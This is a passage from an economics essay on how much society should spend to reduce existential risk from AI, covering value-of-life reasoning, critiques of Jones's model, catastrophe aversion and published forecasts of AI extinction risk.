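The rough product that Jones started with makes a very different assumption about early spending. If 1% more spending always removes a ten-thousandth of the risk, then going from $1 billion to $1.01 billion achieves about as much as going from $1 trillion to $1.01 trillion. The first few dollars are then enormously effective, and the best amount is never zero. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, slides for a conference in July 2025, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York puts this version into dollars:

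0.01 × 1% × $10 million = $1,000 per person

This is a total, not an annual sum. For 340 million Americans it is $340 billion, or $34 billion a year if they spread it over a decade. That annual sum is about 0.1% of GDP, far below 15.8%, but it is far above the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley proposed for AI.

The paper's optimal spending is therefore $34 billion a year under one assumption about effectiveness and zero under another, and the evidence doesn't favour either. The cheapest measures are probably more effective than the exponential curve implies, because the world has spent so little on AI safety that the most promising projects may still lack money. But researchers may not know which projects are promising, in which case some of the first dollars will be wasted.

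In the August 2025 slides, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. At $10 million per life, that spending is worthwhile for Americans if it lowers extinction risk by at least 1 in 34,000. His baseline curve gives a reduction of only about 1 in 89,000. The claim is believable, but justifying the first $100 billion requires a stronger argument than the model provides.

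### Lashkari's doubts

Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" but questions most of its parts, including the probability of a catastrophe. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that framing and overconfidence distort answers to such surveys, and that people tend to compress probabilities and so overestimate the chance of rare events. He also quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

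In matched units the survey matters a great deal, although Jones could reasonably say, when he chose 1% as his baseline, that he was being cautious and that it hardly mattered. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year and a 1% risk would justify none, so the optimal amount depends on whether the researchers are right to within a factor of about two.

Lashkari also considers ambiguity aversion, the dislike of not knowing the odds. In one standard model, a person judges each level of spending by the worst plausible probability and chooses the level that does best by that measure. If the plausible risks run from 0.1% to 10%, this person acts as though the risk were 10%, and should spend heavily. But the effectiveness of safeguards is ambiguous too. If one plausible possibility is a 10% risk that no safeguard can reduce, the worst case is equally bad at every level of spending, and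 paying for safeguards looks pointless. Ambiguity aversion strengthens the case for spending only when people are fairly confident that the safeguards work.

Another difficulty is that Jones models safeguards as purchases that leave the pace of AI development unchanged. Lashkari observes that most of the measures in a well-known list of proposals by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would also affect how AI is developed. A licensing rule or a limit on what a system may do requires little public spending, but the loss from delayed benefits may be large. Jones's x doesn't include such losses. Lashkari put American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so the baseline plan would have meant spending roughly sixteen times as much on making AI safe as companies were spending to build it.

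Society can also adjust its spending as it learns. Jones's representative person decides once, at the start, and keeps to that decision for ten years. Lashkari sketches a version in which people choose again each year as they find out more about how dangerous AI is. They might begin with modest spending, much of it on research into the risk itself, and raise it quickly if the news were bad. A result of zero under today's average estimate would be a poor guide to what to spend after a serious warning.

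Some of the possible catastrophes Lashkari lists would kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or a lasting concentration of power, so a value of life can't be used to measure their harm. He also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. Jones treats them as the same, since his model multiplies one person's loss by the number of people.

### What governments have paid for asteroid defence

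Chevalier tested that assumption against behaviour. Asteroids resemble AI in that a large one could kill everybody, and deflecting it would benefit every country, not only the one that did it. The technology for deflecting asteroids is much better understood. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

Chevalier puts the annual chance of an impact fatal to all or a substantial part of the United States at 2.4 in a million. She guesses that NASA's programme has halved this, which over ten years lowers the risk by 12 in a million and saves about 4,100 American lives on average. The programme cost roughly $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones used.

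The estimate is probably too low. About two fifths of the 2.4 in a million comes from smaller asteroids that might destroy an American city, and Chevalier counts each of these as though it would kill all 340 million Americans. Leaving these asteroids out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still far below any official figure.

Chevalier suggests that spending may be low because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, rather than because they care little about extinction. She cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. But her comparison suggests that the sums in Jones's paper are well beyond what governments have been willing to pay for this kind of protection, even when they knew what to buy. Her overall verdict on the paper was favourable, and she found its core conclusion, that society should invest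 significantly in reducing the risk, "incontrovertible".

Saving someone from AI is worth less if a pandemic is likely to kill them soon afterwards. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck have studied this problem for several catastrophes at once. Jones would allow for it through the discount factor β and thinks the effect is small. *The Paradox of Doom* reaches the gloomier conclusion that people who expect extinction become more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less incentive to invest in preventing it.

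### Paying for a safe abundance

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who built that model, have also estimated what people would pay to eliminate the risk from AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), they imagine a planner who acts in everyone's interest. The planner can choose an ordinary future in which the economy grows by 1.75% a year, or hand control to an AI that makes it grow by perhaps 30% a year but might kill everyone.

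The largest extinction risk the planner would accept depends almost entirely on θ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the paper's preferred case, where θ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, the planner accepts an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. (One passage of the paper prints 0.0028%, but the tables and the later discussion agree on 0.28%.) The limit rises to 45% if θ is 1 and falls to about 1 in 87,000 if θ is 2.

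These differences are so large because, when θ is above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling, however much people consume. Working back from the paper's tables, today's consumption already provides about 99.5% of the maximum when θ is 1.5. Even unlimited wealth could add only the remaining 0.5%, so nobody would accept more than about a 0.5% chance of losing everything to get it. When θ is 1, there is no ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds as much satisfaction as the last.

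The ceiling is so close because Growiec and Prettner set a very low level of consumption at which life would stop being worth living. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which fits a measure in dollars with the level set at one dollar a year. As a result, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when θ is 1.5, whereas Jones's $10 million implies about 4.5. The 0.28% limit therefore depends on a value of life nearly a hundred times the one in official use, and someone who starts from the official figure shouldn't rely on it.

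To estimate willingness to pay, the paper uses θ = 1, where a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption. This is more than twice Jones's figure but at least comparable with it. Willingness to pay here is the share of consumption people would give up, every year and forever, to live in the fast-growing economy with no risk rather than with some risk. They would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1% chance now and another 1% chance fifty years later, they would give up about 25% in the same middle case, and at least 10% in every case the paper considers.

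Giving up 87.5% of consumption is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the economy in question grows by 30% a year. People would be back at today's level of consumption within seven years and would go on getting richer. Someone who doubts that AI will bring such growth has no reason to accept the 87.5% figure.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Their results support this less directly than Jones's model would if its units matched. They calculate what people would pay to remove a risk completely, but not how much risk a given amount of spending would remove. If nobody knows how to make AI safe, spending won't reduce the risk, even if people are willing to pay 87.5% of consumption. Their planner also values consumption into the infinite future, beyond the lifetimes of people now alive.

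The choice of θ is also open to dispute. Growiec and Prettner take 1.5 from studies of how people work, save and invest. Lashkari's slides contain a different estimate, based on the income elasticity of the VSL. If that elasticity is between 0.5 and 1, θ is between about 0.3 and 0.8. Growiec and Prettner include θ = 0.7 in their tables. At that value, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would accept any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty.

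## Whether a price for small risks holds when everyone could die together

All of these calculations take the price people put on small, separate risks and apply it to a single event that would kill everybody. Pega and colleagues note that typical studies concern a change of about 1 in 10,000 in one person's chance of dying this year. An extinction risk may be much larger, and extinction would leave nobody to mourn, inherit or rebuild.

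### What a person can afford

At the US value per life, cutting the risk by a full percentage point would cost each person $142,000. Few people have that much to spare, and economic theory doesn't predict that they would pay it.

The theory behind the VSL assumes that people maximise expected utility, meaning satisfaction weighted by probability. Suppose a person has resources w and will survive the year with probability s. Being alive with w brings satisfaction u(w), and being dead brings none. If a safeguard raises the chance of survival by δ, the most this person would pay, v, is the sum that leaves them exactly as well off as before:

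(s + δ) × u(w − v) = s × u(w)

When δ is tiny, the solution is v = δ × VSL. As δ grows, v rises more slowly, for two reasons. Each dollar spent on safety leaves the person poorer, so the next dollar is harder to give up. The person also becomes more likely to live, and therefore to miss the money. People who will probably die have little reason to save, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "dead-anyway" effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. v can't exceed w, however large δ is.

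Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, turned this reasoning into a formula. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, and money is worth nothing to the dead, then

v = w × [1 − (s ÷ (s + δ))^(s × VSL ÷ w)]

The table applies the formula to someone who has $85,000, about one year's US GDP per person, and a 1% chance of dying this year. The last column shows the compensation this person would demand for an equal increase in risk, calculated from the same formula.

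| Change in risk | VSL × change in risk | Most they would pay for the cut | Least they would accept for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $14.20 | $14.20 | $14.20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,420 | $1,408 | $1,432 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,200 | $13,070 | $15,460 |
| 1 in 100 | $142,000 | $68,900 | $371,000 |

Simple multiplication overstates the value of a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk by less than 1%. It overstates the value of a 1-in-800 cut, which would cost a fifth of the person's resources, by about 10%, and gives about twice the correct value for a 1-in-100 cut. Shulman and Thornley assumed that their package would lower each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800, where the error is only about 5%.

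The difference is greatest when death is certain. *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint* (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2021) estimates that a person would pay at most $251,000 to escape certain death, even though the same person's VSL is $4.98 million. Multiplying $251,000 by everyone alive gives $2.1 quadrillion, or about 18 years of world output, which people could conceivably pay over a lifetime. But $251,000 is too low a value to use for small cuts in risk, for which people pay at about twenty times that rate.

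### Rich people, poor people and borrowed money

In Hammitt's formula, the size of risk at which multiplication fails depends on the ratio of the VSL to a person's resources. If the VSL is proportional to income, this ratio is the same for everyone, so multiplication fails at the same size of risk for a Malawian as for an American. If an analyst applies the American VSL to both, it fails at a much smaller risk for the Malawian. A cut of 1 in 100,000 is then valued at $142, or 13% of the average Malawian income in 2015. With a VSL of 20 times income, the floor that Robinson and colleagues set for poor countries, even a cut of one percentage point would be valued at only a fifth of a year's income.

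Hammitt doubts that people would pay as much for large cuts in risk as the theory predicts. For a household with an income of $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million, the formula gives a payment of $48,600 to remove a 1% risk. That would leave $11,400, while American households with about that income spend $25,800 a year on housing and food ($18,600 and $7,200). The payment would fall to $15,900 if the VSL rose ten times as fast as income, but that is far above any existing estimate.

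One explanation is that people keep separate mental budgets and won't spend rent money on safety. Another is that the prediction is right and survival is worth nearly everything they have. Hammitt cites a survey that asked people to imagine having a fatal disease. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of a cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of staying solvent.

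The formula can justify such a sacrifice because, under it, losing most of a year's resources reduces satisfaction only slightly. Someone can give up at most 1% of their satisfaction to remove a 1% risk of death. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) showed that expected utility always sets such a ceiling, which falls in proportion to the probability of the catastrophe. For the person with $85,000, spending 81% of the money reduces satisfaction by the full 1%. Anyone who thinks that losing four fifths of a year's income would reduce satisfaction by much more than 1% should expect people to pay less.

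The result also depends heavily on how quickly people have to pay. If the person could draw on forty years of average American consumption, about $2.2 million, the formula gives $137,000 for removing the 1% risk, only 4% below the simple product. Most households can't borrow that much, but Hammitt points out that governments can borrow for them and spread the cost over later years. A single country could pay for a large safeguard this way, but the whole world has nobody to borrow from and would have to take the labour and materials out of current output.

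### When people would have to be paid

The compensation people would demand for accepting more risk has no such ceiling. Under Hammitt's formula, the person with $85,000 would demand $371,000 to accept an extra 1% risk of death, about $450 million for an extra 5% and $3.8 trillion for an extra 10%. No sum would make certain death acceptable. If satisfaction has an upper limit, as in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, people will refuse any sum even at risks well below 100%.

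The measure to use depends on whether people have a right not to be endangered. If they do, whoever creates the risk owes them what they would accept to bear it. If they have to buy their safety instead, the amount is limited by what they can pay. In the table, the two measures are almost equal at a risk of 1 in 10,000 but differ more than fivefold at 1 in 100.

Surveys also find a large gap for other reasons. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports a British study in which people on average wanted about six times as much to put up with a road injury as they would pay to avoid it, although the injury healed fully within 18 months. American values draw on wage studies, which measure what workers accept for taking a risk, so Jones-Lee and Spackman think these values are arguably compensation figures already. An analyst who used the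 $14.2 million and then raised it because developers impose the risk might be making the same correction twice.

A high starting risk also raises the price. Hammitt calculates that someone with a 50% chance of dying this year may have a VSL nearly twice that of someone with a 1% chance, because money matters less to a person who may not live to spend it. People who think extinction is as likely as not should therefore pay more for a small cut in the risk, unless they have already spent most of their money.

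### One accident or thirty

In the standard model, it makes no difference whether one person's risk is linked to another's. Avoiding a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying alone is worth as much to a person as avoiding the same chance of dying with everyone else. The formula for extinction therefore treats a one-in-a-million chance that all 8.3 billion people die as being as bad as 8,300 certain deaths.

Many writers on risk have assumed that society would pay extra to avoid deaths that come all at once. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that this preference, called catastrophe aversion, conflicts with fairness. Suppose an official must choose between letting one person die for certain while another is safe and exposing both to independent 50% risks. Both choices cause one death on average. Sharing the risk is fairer, but an official who does so accepts a 25% chance that both die.

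Keeney assumed that the two risks were independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, in which people tend to die from a common cause. The result settles little about extinction, which already threatens everyone equally, so spreading the risk could not make it fairer.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to prefer facing a risk of death together. In his example, a family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying whether they travel together or apart. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that nobody dies and a one-in-four chance that they all die, leaving none of them to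 grieve.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies that put such questions to people. In 13 of the 19 results they summarised, people tended to accept the more catastrophic option. In three they tended to avoid it, and three were mixed. In one experiment, a public health officer could give 100 islanders equal doses of a scarce serum, or give 50 of them a double dose and the rest none. The expected number of deaths was ten either way, and 52 of 53 people chose equal doses, although this made very large death tolls more likely.

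Some studies, however, have found catastrophe aversion. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others or let all 100 run a 1% risk each. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 people approved of the sacrifice, but when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the shared risk. A study of nuclear power also found catastrophe aversion, perhaps because people dread accidents they can't control.

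### The British evidence on large accidents

A fire at King's Cross station in 1987 killed 31 people, and London Underground later paid for research on whether it should spend more to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one. In 1994 researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that 67% disagreed and 20% agreed. Rheinberger and Treich say the 67% thought separate accidents were worse, but people who saw no difference would also have disagreed.

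A second question separated the two views by asking people whether they would spend a fixed budget on preventing small accidents or large ones, if either choice would prevent the same number of deaths. Of those asked, 46% preferred to prevent small accidents, 23% preferred to prevent large ones, and 31% thought the two equally good. The researchers first calculated that people valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. When they later changed their method of averaging, the ratio fell to 0.79.

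British Rail had meanwhile been using a value of £2 million for accidents that threatened many people, 2.8 times the figure for roads. The rail industry abandoned the separate value in 2003. Two surveys in 2006, of nearly 3,000 people in total, found premiums of only 18% for a large collision caused by a signal failure and 11% for a large fire in a tunnel.

The world total at the HSE value is £18.8 quadrillion. Multiplying it by the ratios 0.79 and 1.18 gives £14.9 quadrillion and £22.2 quadrillion. Both results are closer to the original total than most of the other disputed figures are to each other. But an event that kills 8.3 billion people is more than a hundred million times larger than the accidents in these surveys, so it would be reckless to rely on the ratios for such an event.

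People's answers may also reflect something other than how bad they think the deaths are. Some of the Underground passengers doubted that money could prevent large accidents, since the cause of each is unique and hard to predict. This doubt is about whether safeguards work, so an analyst who lowered the value per life because of it would count it twice. Rheinberger and Treich also discuss psychological numbing, in which people can't feel the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000. Results explained by numbing would be poor evidence that the thousandth death matters less.

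Rheinberger and Treich quote a case closer to extinction from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million Americans, and another will certainly kill 200. Sunstein would deal with the first problem first, because losing two thirds of the population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. This reasoning is sound for a country that has to go on afterwards. Keeney allowed for this in a second paper, *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities*, which separates the direct harm of deaths from their indirect effect on society.

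But that indirect effect falls on survivors, and extinction leaves none. If future people don't count, Sunstein's argument supports adding a premium for a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people and leaves 3.3 billion alive. The simple formula counts only the 5 billion deaths, not what happens to the survivors.

Dread may justify a higher price for extinction itself. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, researchers in Taiwan found VSLs of $3 million to $12 million for a vaccine. Hammitt puts these at roughly 1.5 to 6 times earlier Taiwanese values for lung disease and cancer from air pollution, but asks whether people had made a considered judgement or were panicking. Rheinberger and Treich report that Posner raised the value of a life to $28 million to reflect the horror of extinction, which gave a total of $336 quadrillion for a future population of 12 billion. In another calculation, Posner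 cut the value of a life to $50,000. The higher figure is 560 times the lower, and horror is a weak basis for either.

### Broome's unknown victim

The philosopher John Broome raised a more basic objection in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose a project will kill one person out of 10,000, and nobody knows which. If each would accept $1,420 to run the risk, the project passes a cost-benefit test as long as it brings in more than $14.2 million. Now suppose someone discovers the victim's name the day before the decision. The victim would accept no sum, so the project fails the test. Broome argued that the project is equally bad in both cases, since one person dies either way, and that officials shouldn't approve it merely because they don't yet know who will die.

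Rheinberger and Treich suggest that a known victim's willingness to pay might be infinite. Strictly, only the compensation the victim would demand is unlimited, since they can't pay more than they have. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) avoids this difficulty by covering only decisions about whole groups at risk, not help to "a specific, known individual".

Everyone knows who the victims of extinction would be, but not whether it will happen. This weakens Broome's objection in one respect. A road scheme that will kill one person in 10,000 is certain to kill someone, whereas a project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction will most probably kill nobody. If every person accepted $14.20 to run that risk, they would all be taking the same gamble, and nobody's agreement would depend on hoping that someone else will be the victim.

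But the objection applies again if the outcome is already settled and people don't know it. An AI system may already contain a flaw that will lead it to kill everyone. The one-in-a-million chance then describes the developers' ignorance of whether it does. If someone found the flaw tomorrow, no one would accept any payment to let the system run, and Broome could ask why today's ignorance should make the same system acceptable. The best answer is that people have to decide with the information they have. That answer is weaker when they could easily have found out more, so Broome's argument supports testing a dangerous system before agreeing on a price for its risk.

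Nobody has asked the 8.3 billion people now alive whether they accept a risk of extinction. Governments also impose ordinary risks without asking each citizen, but they can at least compensate the families of those who die. After extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

### Heirs, loved ones and later generations

Hammitt's full model includes a bequest, the satisfaction a person gets from passing wealth on. It makes an ordinary death slightly less bad for the person who dies, but it would be worth nothing if the heirs died too. Suppose that leaving an estate to one's family gives 5% of the satisfaction of staying alive to use it. An ordinary death then takes away 95% of that satisfaction and extinction takes away all of it, so people should pay about 5% more to avoid extinction. The correction could be larger for parents of young children, who buy life insurance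 to provide for their children, which it could not do if everyone died.

Family ties also give people a reason to pay more to prevent a shared death. Part of the reason to prevent a road death is to spare the relatives grief, and Schelling's example of a family shows that a common fate removes that grief. But few parents would be comforted to learn that their children would die when they did, because they want their children to live even if they aren't there to see it. The formula counts each child once, at the child's own VSL, and adds nothing for what the parents would pay. Adding the parents' full amount might be too much, because the usual objection to counting altruism applies when the children will share the cost.

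The philosopher Samuel Scheffler described a further loss in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asked readers to imagine living out a normal life while knowing that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. Scheffler argued that most people would be appalled, and that many of their activities would lose their point. A cancer researcher whose work will take fifty years would have little reason to continue. Scheffler thought art, scholarship and politics would suffer too, because people who value these things usually see themselves as part of something that will outlast them.

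Scheffler's other example was a world in which everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, so present-generation accounting gives no value to preventing it, but if Scheffler is right, the living would still lose a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that knowing humanity was coming to an end reduced the value of everyone's remaining life by a tenth. Lowering the chance of universal infertility by one in a million would then be worth a tenth of $118 billion, or $11.8 billion, even if we gave no weight to the people who would never be born.

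Scheffler's argument adds less to the value of preventing a sudden extinction next year, because the victims would have no time to despair and the formula already counts the loss of their whole lives. It matters most for catastrophes that people can see coming, or that would arrive after most people now alive have died. It also depends on a guess about how people would react. People have always known that the species will end some day, and they seem to carry on much as usual.

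### Several catastrophes and one budget

A safeguard may pass a cost-benefit test alone and fail once a government has paid for others. Martin and Pindyck showed this in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), using a model in which several kinds of disaster can each destroy part of the world's consumption. Suppose people would give up 20% of their consumption for ever to be rid of either of two disasters. With a standard measure of how much more a loss hurts when people are poor (a coefficient of 2), the combined willingness to pay satisfies

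1 ÷ (1 − both) − 1 = [1 ÷ (1 − 0.20) − 1] + [1 ÷ (1 − 0.20) − 1] = 0.5

which gives 33%, not 40%. If preventing each disaster costs 18% of consumption, both projects pass when an analyst examines them one at a time. But after people have paid for one, they would give up only 16.7% of what remains to prevent the other, so the second fails. With one disaster gone, they expect to be richer, and the remaining disaster would hurt less.

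In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), Martin and Pindyck added deaths to the model by converting them into an equivalent fall in consumption. Using the VSL, they found that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, and that the risk of pandemics raises what people would pay to avoid purely economic disasters.

Dangers that could kill everyone interact in another way, because removing one makes it slightly more valuable to remove another. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 10% chance of causing extinction, so the chance of surviving both is 81%. Removing one raises that chance by nine percentage points, to 90%, and then removing the other raises it by ten, to 100%.

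The limit on what people can pay matters more for expensive safeguards. The person with $85,000 would pay about $48,100 for a safeguard that halved a 1% risk of death. Two such safeguards together remove the whole 1% and are worth $68,900, but adding their separate values gives $96,200, which is more than the person has. An analyst who valued AI safety, pandemic defence and nuclear security separately and then added the results could make the same mistake. The mistake is trivial for cheap measures such as Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost about 0.2% of American output a year and hardly affect what people could pay for anything else.

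### Why this sum is finite

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a very different result for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). According to his "dismal theorem", the expected loss has no upper limit if the harm grows without bound as consumption falls towards zero and the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks too slowly to offset that growth.

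Suppose, as a simplified example, that each step up in severity makes the harm ten times greater and a fifth as likely. Each step then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. If each step were instead a twentieth as likely, it would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be finite. Scientists have too few observations of extreme warming to know which pattern holds.

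When only the lives of people now alive are counted, the largest possible loss is the death of all of them. At the American VSL, that loss is $118 quadrillion, however horrible the manner of death. Weitzman considered a similar limit, which he linked to the VSL, but found that the answer then depended heavily on where the limit was set. Rheinberger and Treich note that much of the debate over the theorem concerned its utility function, the assumption that lets the harm grow without bound.

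A finite total is more useful to a government because it lets officials compare safeguards. If the expected loss from every catastrophe is infinite, removing a billionth of the risk looks as valuable as removing half. But the limit comes from what the analyst decides to leave out. Someone who counts future generations, or who thinks that some fates are much worse than death, has no reason to accept $118 quadrillion as the most that people could lose.

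### Which way the corrections point

The table shows how each correction changes the simple product, assuming that each person's VSL is proportional to their income.

| Correction | Direction | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| People can pay only what they have | Lowers | Under 1% for a cut of 1 in 10,000; about half for a cut of 1 in 100 |
| Compensation replaces payment | Raises | About 1% for a change of 1 in 10,000; 2.6 times for 1 in 100 |
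| The starting risk is very high | Raises | Up to double at a 50% risk |
| Deaths come all at once | Either | 0.79 to 1.18 times in British rail surveys |
| People dread the danger | Raises | Perhaps double |
| No heirs remain | Raises | A few per cent, more for parents |
| No relatives remain to grieve | Lowers | Unknown |
| Present lives depend on later ones | Raises | Unknown; greatest for a slow or distant end |
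| Several safeguards share one budget | Lowers | Small unless the total bill is large |

For a safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, more of these corrections raise the value than lower it, and those with a known size would at most roughly double it. Adjusting for world incomes matters more, cutting the total by about 70%. For a reduction of one percentage point, analysts should first decide whether to measure what people would pay for the reduction or what they would need to be paid to forgo it, then replace the simple product with a curve like Hammitt's.

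## How much risk a safeguard removes

A price per life is useful only if the safeguard prevents some deaths. The formula needs the fall in extinction probability that the safeguard causes, and nobody has ever measured such a fall. An analyst can at least split the guess into three parts:

fall in risk = total risk × share that safeguards could remove × share of that which this safeguard removes

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, good safeguards everywhere could remove half of that risk, and one developer's new safeguard achieves a thousandth of that reduction. The new safeguard then lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 5 in a million, which is worth about $590 billion at the US value per life. If any of the three guesses is ten times too high, so is the estimated benefit. Surveys and forecasts give some evidence on the total risk, less on the share that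 safeguards could remove, and almost none on what a single safeguard contributes.

### Forecasts of the total

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November, gives the newest estimate. It surveys 241 language models on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much the same human writing, which probably included earlier surveys on this question.

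The latest human forecasts, from May and June 2026, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked its panel of AI experts about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

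Many discussions still cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Of its 2,778 participants, 1,321 answered the question later given to the language models. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers, and using it instead of the median would make a benefit estimate about three times as large. When researchers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard a slightly altered version of the question, the mean was 50.5%, probably in large part because worried people were more likely to attend. The question also covers permanent disempowerment, so these percentages, like Ord's figure for AI, include outcomes that many people might survive.

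In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, more than 200 people spent four months making forecasts, including separate ones for extinction and catastrophe. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on shorter-term questions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and domain experts put it at 3%. For AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. Extinction made up about 18% of the catastrophe risk for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Applying those shares to the 2026 panel gives an extinction risk by 2100 of roughly 0.4% to 0.5% with slow progress and 1.8% to 2.5% with rapid progress. This conversion is crude because it combines forecasts made by different people in different years.

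### Wrong about progress

Superforecasters have forecast AI progress poorly. On average they gave a 9.7% chance to advances that then happened, while domain experts gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress.

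In mathematics, for example, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts gave it only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026.

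It is tempting to conclude that the superforecasters' 0.38% must be far too low and the experts' 3% about right. But a forecast of extinction combines two judgements:

extinction risk = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance that it then kills everyone

Faster progress mainly affects whether and when powerful AI arrives. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving this century. If the forecaster then learned that it was certain to arrive, the estimate would rise to 0.38% ÷ 0.40, or 0.95%, still less than a third of the experts' figure. An early arrival may also be more dangerous, because society would have less time to prepare. The 2026 panel's forecasts include this effect, and they are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The same increase would raise the superforecasters' 0.38% to 1.9%.

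The experts' better record on progress doesn't show that they are right about danger either. Extinction forecasts can't be scored in the ordinary way, and people who expect AI to be dangerous may be more likely to study it. Close study doesn't bring agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

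### The tournament in dollars

The forum essay *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* converts the tournament's figures into money. It multiplies each probability by the projected population to get the expected deaths, then takes 1% of them. It values each of these deaths at $7 million and discounts at 3% a year from the end of the period. The 1% is relative to the starting risk, so cutting a 0.38% risk by 1% lowers the probability of extinction by 38 in a million.

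For AI the essay uses only the superforecasters' figures. In the table, the experts' rows scale those results up in proportion to the risk.

| Forecast of extinction from AI | Probability | Value of a 1% cut to the US | Value of a 1% cut to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.0001% | $0.02 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Experts, by 2030 | 0.02% | $4 billion | $94 billion |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.03% | $3.4 billion | $89 billion |
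| Experts, by 2050 | 1.1% | $125 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | $10.5 billion | $275 billion |
| Experts, by 2100 | 3% | $83 billion | $2.2 trillion |

A safeguard that removes a fixed fraction of the risk is worth 200 times as much under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times as much for 2050 and 8 times as much for 2100. The choice of forecaster therefore affects the safeguard's value more than the fivefold gap between the American and British values per life. Using the current US figure of $14.2 million per life would roughly double the values in every row.

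The experts' 2050 row shows a higher value than their 2100 row, although the risk is lower, because the essay places every death at the end of the period and 78 years of discounting at 3% divides the value by ten. The 2100 rows don't really belong in present-generation accounting, because most of the people who would die in 2100 have not been born. About two thirds of those who would die in 2050 are already alive.

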